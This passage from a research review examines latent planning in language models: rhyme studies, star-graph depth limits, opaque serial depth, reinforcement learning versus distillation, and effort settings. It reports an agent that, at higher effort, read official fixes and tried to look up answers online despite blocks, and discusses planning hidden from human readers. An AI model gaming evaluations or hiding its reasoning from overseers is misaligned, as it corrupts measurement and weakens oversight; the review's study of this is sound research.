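Results were weaker for couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so those features cause the rhyme. But the rest of the altered second line suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did. The researchers removed the last word from both versions and had the model fill it in while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both.

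In a few exceptions, the larger models had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that became active a little early and led them to write a whole phrase like "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen think this may be the beginning of longer planning, but such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

### Steering the rhyme

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to a much stronger conclusion, that latent planning is universal and present in models with as few as one billion parameters. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

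The researchers used steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to bring out a particular behaviour. To make one, they averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines with one rhyme, did the same for lines with another rhyme, and took the difference. They added one and a half times this difference at a single token near the end of the first line of a couplet. Without steering, Gemma2 9B continued "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

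In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced its usual one. The exceptions were models that rhymed badly even without steering.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second line of a couplet, removed its last word and had the model supply one. Without the first line, nothing in the prompt showed that the word should rhyme. If "And stood for years, enduring every" still tends to produce "trick", then the rhyme must have influenced the earlier words. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When a line had been steered toward a new rhyme, models produced that rhyme at similar rates. In all 23 models, steering also changed whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before the answer to a question.

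### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan was at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and got a far more restrictive result.

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, most clearly in the biggest models of each family. To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui copied activations from one run of a model into another, a method called activation patching. They ran a model on a line ending in "fear" and pasted its activations at one position into a run on the same line ending in "fright". If the model then wrote a line that rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear", the pasted activations had carried the rhyme.

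Pasting at the rhyme word worked in all but the smallest Qwen models. Pasting at the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where the second line took the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break but the model did not use it, as Hanna and Ameisen warned can happen with probes.

The 63% comes from five pairs of prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. But the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be noise, and it appeared again when Ma and Rui used steering vectors instead of patching. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. About halfway up the network, these heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

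### Why the verdicts differ

The two teams' measurements mostly agree, although Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal from one billion parameters and Ma and Rui find it only in Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also tried steering at the line break, which had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B. On the models both teams tested, they disagree about what counts as planning.

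Suppose a model chooses its rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the second line, by attending back to "brick". Changing the activations at "brick" would change this model's rhyme too, so steering there can't show that a model had formed a plan. Steering at the line break is a harder test, since the model could still attend to the original word. If the rhyme changes to match the steering anyway, the model is relying on something it prepared earlier.

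The teams also disagree about whether the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that it did in every model, while Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen-3. Their tests differed in strictness. In Maar and colleagues' test, a line passes if the right rhyme can be guessed from its other words more often than chance, and a couple of words can be enough for that. After "bathed in golden", for instance, almost anyone would guess "light", so a model could settle on that phrase three words from the end and still pass. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the steered line set up the new rhyme better than the original line did. They found occasional phrases like "in the night", which fits the idea that most of the preparation happens late.

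Open models of up to about 30 billion parameters therefore seem to keep track of the rhyme sound and arrange the last few words to fit it. There's much less evidence that they pick a rhyming word at the start of a line and build the whole line around it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did with the word "rabbit". The Haiku result is based on a modest number of poems, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is closed.

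### Longer stretches of text

Couplets are a favourable case, because the model can tell from the form that a constraint is coming and roughly where. Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

A model might still plan at a coarser level than single words. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories, and labelled each main event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The stories had about 12 events each, and probes could predict the type of event at least four events ahead better than guessing from how often each type occurred overall.

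But stories are predictable, so any attentive reader might be able to guess much of this. When Jung and colleagues trained predictors on only the text so far, the probes clearly beat them only for the next event. Steering also gave mixed results. Steering OLMo, one of the four models, towards events about relationships changed how many of them it wrote. The same steering had no comparable effect on Gemma, although the probes could read Gemma's next event at least as well as OLMo's.

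Models that write out their reasoning might work out the answer before they start, so that the written reasoning doesn't affect it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found early signs of the final answer in the activations, but they were vague. Answers read from these signs were less accurate than the answers the models gave without written reasoning, and far less accurate than those they gave after writing out their reasoning.

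Path-finding provides some evidence that models compare alternatives, a part of consequentialist planning that the rhyme studies barely touch. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined models that had to choose a route when more than one was correct. Before they answered, their activations held information about the correct route they would not take. They held about 7.6 times as much information about that route as about irrelevant routes on short problems, but only about 1.5 times as much on long ones. This is consistent with the models considering several options, though holding information about a route isn't the same as comparing it with another.

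### A test that requires looking ahead

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps an unwritten plan can have, which the work above does not measure clearly. It used a puzzle called a star graph, in which several branches of equal length run out from a centre.

In a small example, the centre is node 12, and its three branches are 12–5–31–8, 12–27–3–19 and 12–40–16–22. The model gets the nine links as pairs of numbers in random order (16–22, 12–5, 3–19 and so on), followed by the start, 12, and the target, 19. It must name the first node on the way to the target without writing out any steps.

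The candidates are 5, 27 and 40. Each links to the centre and to one further node, and the numbers are arbitrary, so nothing nearby distinguishes them. A model can find the right one only by following each branch to its end or by tracing back from the target. The target, 19, links to 3, which links to 27, which links to the centre, 12, so the answer is 27. Xu and colleagues count this as three steps. A longer branch needs more steps of the same kind. A model that guesses among the candidates is right a third of the time.

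Planning without writing it down is a minimal form of choosing an action by its outcome. When the model's first token has to be the answer, it can't spread the work over several tokens. Within a forward pass, information moves up through a fixed number of layers, and a result from one layer is available only to the layers above it. Writing a result down gets around this limit because the next pass can start from it.

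### How deep the models got

Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of a single depth, using only the right answers and not the steps in between. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they turned off its written reasoning and put solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Training from scratch | 3 steps |
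| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 steps |
| Qwen 3-8B and Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuning | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

A transformer is the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. Greater size added little planning depth: GPT-4o is vastly larger than the small transformer but planned only two steps further. Larger models handled extra branches much better, but with added depth a model could go from nearly perfect at one depth to guessing at the next. Giving the small transformer 32 layers instead of 8 made no difference.

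These figures favor the models in one respect, because any accuracy reliably above chance counts as success. At six steps, GPT-5.4 was right 83% of the time with two branches, where guessing gives 50%, and 42% of the time with ten branches, where guessing gives 10%. Without the examples in the prompt, it managed only five steps. The tests of the two OpenAI models used only 100 graphs for each combination of depth and branches.

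The models could carry out longer plans than they could learn from direct training. No model trained directly on graphs of six, seven or eight steps beat chance, but the best models, after training on shallower graphs, beat chance on graphs of up to eight steps. On deeper graphs, 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch other than the first, as if the model had traced back from the target and run out of capacity before reaching the first node.

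The main obstacle is finding the method. A model trained only on eight-step graphs gets no credit for tracing back three steps correctly, so it can't build on that partial success. Xu and colleagues checked this by training models to write out the path from the target to the centre. These models solved twenty-step graphs, the deepest tested, after only 20 training updates.

Training on easier graphs also helps. In an earlier experiment by Saparov and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues discuss, small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in a single forward pass, almost without error. They learned how to take a step on the shallow problems and only had to repeat it on the deep ones.

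### What the ceilings support, and what could raise them

Models can plan without writing the plan down, but in these tests such plans were short. If other kinds of planning have similar limits, a model that needs a long chain of dependent steps will usually have to write it out, where people can read it.

The ceilings limit the number of steps that depend on one another, not how far away the outcome is. A model could take a single step to recommend booking a hall a year early, because that is familiar advice. The earlier plan for getting 200 people to an event has only about five links, which is below the seven-step ceiling. A strong model might manage a plan of that length without writing it down, although each link is harder than looking up a pair of numbers. Real problems also contain cues and familiar patterns that are deliberately left out of star graphs, which could make latent planning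 either easier or less necessary.

Newer models may be able to plan further than these results suggest. Xu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-5.4 from March 2026, and companies have released much stronger models since. Nobody seems to have published star-graph scores for them. Xu and colleagues doubt that the limit would suddenly disappear with scale, because it has moved so slowly so far. But GPT-5.4 reached seven steps without fine-tuning, two more than GPT-4o reached with it, so GPT-5.4 could well learn to go further if it were fine-tuned too.

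Training is the bigger uncertainty. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (November 2026), Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues report training small open models with supervision on each intermediate step as well as the final answer. The models then solved the same kind of puzzle 15 to 18 steps deep without writing anything, and up to 31 steps deep with longer training. These depths are well beyond every figure in the table, so the April ceilings are best understood as limits on what models discover when training rewards only the final answer, not on what the networks can compute.

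Theoretical work also suggests that a lack of layers probably isn't what limited the small transformer in the star-graph experiments to three steps of lookahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead. With eight layers, as many as the small transformer had, it could look 33 steps ahead, and each further layer would nearly double that. The comparison is rough, because the two set-ups differ and the theoretical result depends on training with carefully chosen written reasoning.

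Developers could also build models that do more of their reasoning in activations. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compared such models with ordinary ones on graph problems. The models that reasoned in activations represented the intermediate stages of a search, while models that had learned to answer directly relied heavily on a shortcut: counting the links pointing to each candidate answer. So ordinary training may teach a model to rely on shortcuts more than planning, even on a task suited to planning, and a different model design can change that.

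One way to track such changes is to measure how much step-by-step computation a design allows between points where a person could read the result. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed this measure and named it opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines it more specifically. The definition is part of the AI safety organisation's proposal that companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. If readable text is the only thing a model carries from one pass to the next, the number of layers limits this depth. A model that feeds its own activations back in could continue a plan over many passes without writing any of it down, and the star-graph ceilings for ordinary models would be a poor guide to its limits.

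## Where the planning ability comes from, and whether training adds it or only triggers it

If a language model learns to plan from text prediction alone, later training mostly brings out an ability the model already has, and a good prompt might do the same. But if later training creates the ability, no prompt will elicit it from a model that hasn't had that training.

### Five routes from predicting text to pursuing goals

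In the days of GPT-3, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked *how would a language model become goal directed*, given that all it did was continue text. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, answered with five routes:

- The model imitates an agent. Given an experienced organiser's emails, it continues them as that organiser would.
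- The model predicts which action came before a given outcome. Christiano's example is a sentence for it to complete: "At 8 pm X happened, because at 7 pm". The model may answer with something that usually precedes X but wouldn't cause it.
- The model plans in order to predict text better, and the planning then carries over to other situations in unpredictable ways.
- Developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.
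- An outer program asks the model to predict the results of many possible actions, then takes the action with the best predicted result.

Someone asked in a discussion thread how a system that outputs text would come to act in the world, because they couldn't see how it would. In 2026 the same person returned to say it was now "blindingly obvious" how to turn language models into agents. Scaffolds and outer programs turn the model's text into actions.

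Christiano considered imitation the most common route at the time, and not very risky as long as the model imitates somebody with good aims. But he expected people to also use outcome prediction, reinforcement learning and outer programs, because they would get more done. He left open whether reinforcement learning would select and amplify planning that the model already does through imitation or prediction, or create planning from scratch. Most research since then bears on this question.

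### Why predicting text might require planning

During training, gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in the training text. People with plans wrote much of that text. A poet who intends to end a line on "rabbit" writes "like a starving" earlier in the line, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict the middle of the line better than one that uses only grammar. An organiser who has lost a venue compares the remaining halls and then emails the speaker about one of them. A model that could make the same comparison would be better at predicting the email. Gradient descent tends to keep whatever improves prediction, so it should tend to keep machinery that anticipates endings and compares options.

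Christiano extended the argument from other people's plans to the model's own workings. Any predictor has to choose how to use its computation and what to store for later. He expected a predictor to do better across many kinds of text if it made some of these choices by forecasting their results, and he expected gradient descent to favour such predictors for that reason. He admitted that nobody could fill in the details realistically, because they might involve billions of interacting parts, and he called this route more speculative than the others. It also worried him most, because such a model might be predicting text well only as a means to something else.

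The objection is that a model can imitate a planner's writing without planning much. Most words in an organiser's email don't depend on the plan, and a model can often guess the ones that do, since people who lose a venue nearly always apologise and promise news soon. The email also includes the name of the chosen hall but not the comparison that led to it. The model has to produce that name in very few forward passes, so it can form only a short unwritten plan.

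Gradient descent doesn't always find a method that would help. For example, the star-graph models never learned to trace back when trained only on deep graphs. Ordinary text may make such methods easier to learn because it mixes easy and hard cases.

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) examined the question in an artificial environment, where the researchers controlled what the models saw in their initial training. Models that had learned only the individual skills struggled to combine them into long plans, but adding a small amount of long-horizon data helped. So a model that can do each step can't necessarily plan, though it may not need many examples of long plans to learn how. Models that wrote out how each action would change the situation also did better on new problems than models that went straight to the next action. Errors in the example plans accumulated over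 long sequences and severely damaged what the models learned.

### Turning reasoning behaviours up and down

A reasoning model's chain of thought contains many of the moves a planner needs. These may include testing an idea on an example, expressing uncertainty, and backtracking, which means dropping the current approach and trying another. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compared five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 varied tasks. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences, and a larger share of them expressed uncertainty or backtracked.

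The reasoning models were all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that developers trained smaller models on text the stronger model had written. Venhoff and colleagues gave distilled models 500 tasks and used GPT-4o to label the behaviours in their reasoning. They then computed a steering vector for each behaviour by taking the average activation around that behaviour and subtracting the overall average.

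They then tested the vectors on 50 new tasks in three of the models. Adding the backtracking vector made a model backtrack more, and subtracting it made the model backtrack less. The vectors for uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way. An operator who can reach a model's activations can therefore bring out these behaviours without changing the prompt. However, the test only counted how often each behaviour appeared, which doesn't show whether the plans improved.

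Steering can bring out a behaviour in a reasoning model even if that behaviour comes entirely from the model's later training. To test whether this is true of backtracking, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, gave the same reasoning text to the base model Llama-3.1-8B and to the reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it, and computed a backtracking vector from each. The most effective vectors came from activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

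The base model's vector and the reasoning model's vector pointed in similar directions. When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the reasoning model, the model wrote "wait" and "hmm" about as often as it did with its own vector. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model apparently already had some internal signal that later training connected to a new behaviour.

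It's unclear what that signal means. The vector did not simply promote the word "wait", and its direction was active throughout text that contained no backtracking. Random noise also produced some extra uses of "wait". Ward and colleagues studied only this pair of models and present the result as an existence proof. It does show that steering can elicit a behaviour only if the rest of the network can respond to the vector.

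### A base model with borrowed timing

Base models may be able to carry out individual reasoning steps but not use them at the right time. The same team tested this idea in a more ambitious experiment. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) studied nine reasoning models alongside the base models they came from. Developers had trained four of the reasoning models by reinforcement learning, four by distillation, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, first on examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning.

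The researchers first examined what each reasoning model does when it reasons. They collected its reasoning on about 12,000 exam questions, averaged the activations within each sentence, and used a small network called a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, without a predefined list. Another language model then named the categories, using names such as "Applying Known Formulas". A person who labelled one model's 15 categories without seeing those names agreed at least partly with 14 of them.

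Next they made a steering vector for the base model for each category. They ran the base model over text written by the reasoning model and looked for places where the two models predicted different next tokens. They then adjusted the vector for the relevant category until adding it pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's token. They also trained a small extra network to set how strongly to apply each vector.

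Finally they built a hybrid. Both models read the text so far, and where they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations indicate a category, the program adds that category's vector to the base model, and the base model writes the token. The score is the share of the performance gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy).

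For example, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the largest base model solved 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. The hybrid therefore recovered about 94% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model.

| How the reasoning model was trained | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | Further competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 billion | 83% | 95% | 107% |
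| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Distillation | 1.5 billion | −3% | 6% | −9% |
| Distillation | 8 billion | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| Distillation | 14 billion | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| Distillation | 32 billion | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| Both (QwQ-32B) | 32 billion | 29% | 14% | 16% |

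A negative figure means steering made the base model worse. On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering only 5 to 12% of tokens. For models trained on a teacher's reasoning, Venhoff and colleagues report 11%. That figure includes QwQ-32B, but the four purely distilled models average about 8%.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves that its base model can already make, while distillation adds new ones. Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs support the claim about reinforcement learning. Recovery was about 77% with the right vectors. Choosing the category at random cut it to between 20 and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrids worse than the base models.

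The 76% average slightly overstates the hybrids' success. The two smallest models had little to recover, since reinforcement learning had raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model only from 27% to 37% on MATH500. For the two larger models, the hybrids closed only about 50% to 60% of the gap on the two harder problem sets. The remaining gap could come from reasoning moves that reinforcement learning did add, or from the crudeness of steering with a dozen or so vectors.

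The hybrid also depends on the reasoning model, which processes every token and selects where to intervene. Both the vectors and their strengths come from training on the reasoning model's choices. The hybrid is useful as evidence about what the base model contains, but it has little use for an operator who already has a reasoning model.

The low scores for distilled models are harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their way of making vectors may suit those models less well. Ward and colleagues studied the 8-billion-parameter pair in the table, for which the hybrid recovered essentially nothing. The two results are consistent, since in both experiments steering failed to make that base model reason like its distilled version. A distilled model could well have both the old signal that training reused, which Ward and colleagues stress, and the new machinery that the later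 paper stresses.

### More ability, or the same ability more often?

Researchers have also studied the question from the outside, by testing which problems a model can solve at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. In this training, the model answers a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and the model is updated to make right answers more likely.

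Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at some problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will probably seem unable to solve it if tested once, but it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the 2% to 60%, the single-attempt score rises sharply while the score for 256 attempts barely changes. If training teaches the model to solve a problem it never could before, both scores rise.

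Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had a single attempt, but that the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version. They found the same pattern in programming and in problems with pictures. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

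A base model given hundreds of attempts could guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised then, made existing solutions more frequent and didn't add new ones. Distillation did extend what the model could solve, which agrees with the hybrid experiment.

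Even the trained models left much of this ability unused. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and with each one, the trained model scored more than 40 points lower on a single attempt than the base model did with 256 attempts. Though nobody should expect to close that gap completely, it is another sign of how much a model can do occasionally but not reliably.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a short run of reinforcement learning on small models mainly strengthened features for layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. When they steered the untrained model to strengthen the same features, its score under strict marking rose from 5% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Its score improved much less when only the answer was marked. So part of what looks like newly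 released reasoning ability is the model learning to put its answer where the marking program can read it.

In another of their experiments, the trained model solved 29 school problems it had got wrong before training, but the untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training improved more than the layout, since accuracy on the answer alone rose from 30% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. Du and colleagues also found features for arithmetic reasoning that the trained model needed, but adding them to the base model recovered little of the gain. They suspect that reasoning is an ongoing computation that a fixed vector can't supply, which may be why the hybrid, with its constantly changing vectors, did better.

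### The replies

The dispute has continued through 2026. Du and colleagues cite work on both sides. One finding is that even spurious rewards can improve accuracy, which would be very odd if the rewards were teaching the model to reason. Another is that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues using their own measure, the share of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts. Its method finds problems at or just beyond the limit of what a base model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The share solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore extend the range of problems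 a model can solve. However, the new solutions may come from the teacher, with reinforcement learning only making them reliable. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher extends what a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues suggested that the limit might come from training on single answers, without interaction with an environment. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested an agent that could search a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence. For example, to give the nationality of a film's director, the agent must find out who the director is before it can look the person up, so it can't answer with only one search per attempt, however many attempts it makes.

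With 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, including five that the base model missed, but failed one that the base model solved. On a single attempt the base model did slightly better, at 36.3% against 33.5%. Training therefore seemed to let the agent solve more questions without making it more reliable, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do when a task requires gathering information in sequence.

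This is thin evidence for such a strong conclusion. Only six questions were answered correctly by one model and not the other. If a coin toss had decided which model got each one right, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The trained model also gained five and lost one on questions whose two searches were independent, so the comparison doesn't show a benefit specific to sequential tasks. Both models stopped benefiting from extra rounds after the second, so training did not teach longer chains of searches. Zhai and colleagues themselves say the gain came from training shifting probability among strategies that the base model already had.

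Their comparison with imitation is firmer. Another copy of the model, trained on expert solutions to the same 200 problems, solved only 73 of the sequential questions. The copy trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained copy could not, and the reverse was true of one question. The imitation-trained copy's searches also became much less varied. Learning from a teacher therefore doesn't always expand the range of problems a model can solve, and it may matter whether the examples contain a stronger model's full reasoning or only a narrow set of expert solutions.

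### From mathematics to long plans

Most of this evidence is about mathematics, where the problem states the goal, nothing changes while the model thinks, and a program can check the answer. Venhoff and colleagues say that even their reasoning categories lean towards mathematics, although they drew the categories from questions in many subjects. Filling a hall also requires predicting what people will do and revising the plan when those predictions are wrong.

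Reasoning moves such as backtracking probably carry over from mathematics to planning. After a failed proof or a cancelled venue, backtracking means noticing that an approach won't reach the goal and looking for another. The timing of these moves is less certain to carry over. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, training on search questions left the number of solvable mathematics problems unchanged at 84 out of 100. A model that has learned when to check its algebra may still fail to check whether the partners have replied when a plan depends on it.

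The claim that training only makes existing abilities more frequent also becomes less informative as plans get longer. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the base model gets each step right half the time, and no mistake can be repaired. The base model will complete the plan about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete the plan about 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but for practical purposes only the trained model can complete the plan. A test with 256 attempts would almost certainly record this as a new ability.

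Repeated attempts are also less useful outside mathematics. An organiser can't run the same event 256 times and keep the best one. A model could draft 256 plans, but somebody would have to pick the one that would work, because no program exists to mark them. An ability that shows up once in 256 attempts is therefore little use to most people until training or something else makes it reliable.

Direct evidence on long tasks is scarcer. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) trained Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, to carry out tasks on websites, rewarding it for reaching milestones as well as for finishing. Its success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. The star-graph models failed because they got no credit for partial success, and milestone rewards address that problem. But the result doesn't show whether training added an ability or made a rare one common,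 because there is no count of how many of these tasks the untrained model could finish in hundreds of attempts.

For models of up to 32 billion parameters working on mathematics, text prediction probably supplies most of the individual moves, reinforcement learning mainly teaches when to use them, and good teachers can add new ones. Nobody has published the same comparison for the frontier models of late 2026. If timing is much of what a base model lacks, a person or a program could supply it in place of later training by telling the model when to stop and compare its options. This fits Everitt and colleagues' finding that models did better when someone else gave them the subtasks one at a time.

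## How operators get models to plan explicitly, and what that gains

An operator can supply some of a model's planning from outside. The mildest way is to ask for reasoning in the prompt. Stronger ways are to ask for a plan before any action, or to raise the effort setting that developers now build into their models. The strongest way is to have a program simulate several possible futures and choose the action for the model.

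### Asking for reasoning, then for a plan

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. The model can then build on what it has written, as models did on the twenty-step star graphs. But the model still makes every choice, and the prompt doesn't require it to consider alternatives. A model that reasons step by step about filling a hall can justify each tip at length without ever working back from the date. Reasoning models now write intermediate steps unprompted, so asking for them matters less than it did.

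When an operator asks a model to plan before acting, the plan stays in the model's context, so every later action can depend on it. The model writes the plan and chooses the actions, but the operator can decide when it plans. For example, ReAct, a widely used method for building agents, has the model reason before every action.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can plan too often. They ran Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a network of points where the agent could see only a small part at a time. Some agents never planned, while others wrote a new plan every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on. Each setting was run 100 times.

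Agents that planned at intervals beat both extremes. In the network, the agents that planned at every step doubled back the most, probably because each new plan could undo the previous one. Paglieri and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and a text adventure game, and again found that a middling frequency was best. They suggest that an agent should make a new plan only when

expected reward with a new plan − expected reward with the current plan > cost in tokens + cost in time + cost of instability.

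The event agent would gain little from a new plan after each routine email, but a lot after the venue cancels.

When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never. Training an 8-billion-parameter model worked better. They had it imitate example runs that included plans, then used reinforcement learning. It slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model in Crafter while writing 85% fewer tokens. It could also follow plans written by people, which let it collect diamonds, something it never did on its own. These were not reasoning models, and newer models may follow such an instruction more reliably.

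### Raising the effort setting

OpenAI's documentation describes its effort setting as guidance on how much a model should think, with levels that can range from "none" to "max". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar setting for how often and how deeply Claude thinks, though Claude decides on each request whether to think. A higher setting lets the model write more before it acts, but doesn't determine what it writes or which action it takes.

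An operator who raises the effort level therefore gets more reasoning without specifying what kind. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) summarises how developers create these levels. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to respond to effort keywords, Qwen3 cuts off reasoning when a budget runs out, and Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget. These methods mainly control the length of reasoning, and none specifically rewards a model for comparing outcomes.

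Some of the extra reasoning at higher effort goes into comparing options. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row, a board game. GPT-OSS-120B explored more possible moves in its reasoning and won more games at high effort than at medium. But the extra reasoning also goes into other activities. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) sorts agents' reasoning into eight activities, one of which is planning, and doesn't count choosing only the next action as planning. At higher effort, agents could spend less of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already had, and more on fetching, interpreting and checking information and recovering from errors. The paper doesn't list planning among the activities that grew.

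The gains vary a lot between models:

- In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort raised the share of episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version. The model made fewer failed searches, but this doesn't show that it found the cheapest way to recover.
- In *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from images, high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74% and cut Gemini's from 15.5% to 8%. Both models answered the same 200 six-step questions.
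- In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort improved five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and made Kimi K3.1 Pro 3.7 points worse.

Higher effort can also make an agent more likely to look for an existing answer. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol software problems from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. The files included the project's history, which could contain the official fix. The agent read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at the second-highest level, "xhigh". Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. The agent still tried to look up the answer online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh, compared with 9.1% at low effort. Its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

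So part of the apparent gain from effort came from finding answers rather than working them out, which spoils the measurement for an evaluator. It is also a small example of the breadth that worried Yudkowsky, like the event agent that pays people to sit in the hall.

### A program that looks ahead

When operators use a search program, the model usually still proposes actions and judges results, but the program selects which futures to explore, combines the scores and picks an action. One early version, Tree of Thoughts (2023), had the model branch into several lines of reasoning, evaluate them and return to earlier ones. Reasoning via Planning, from the same year, had the model predict the situations its choices would lead to. Neural Chain-of-Thought Search (2026) puts a smaller search inside the chain of thought. It pauses the model after a reasoning step, looks one step ahead along several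 possible continuations, and uses the results to choose one.

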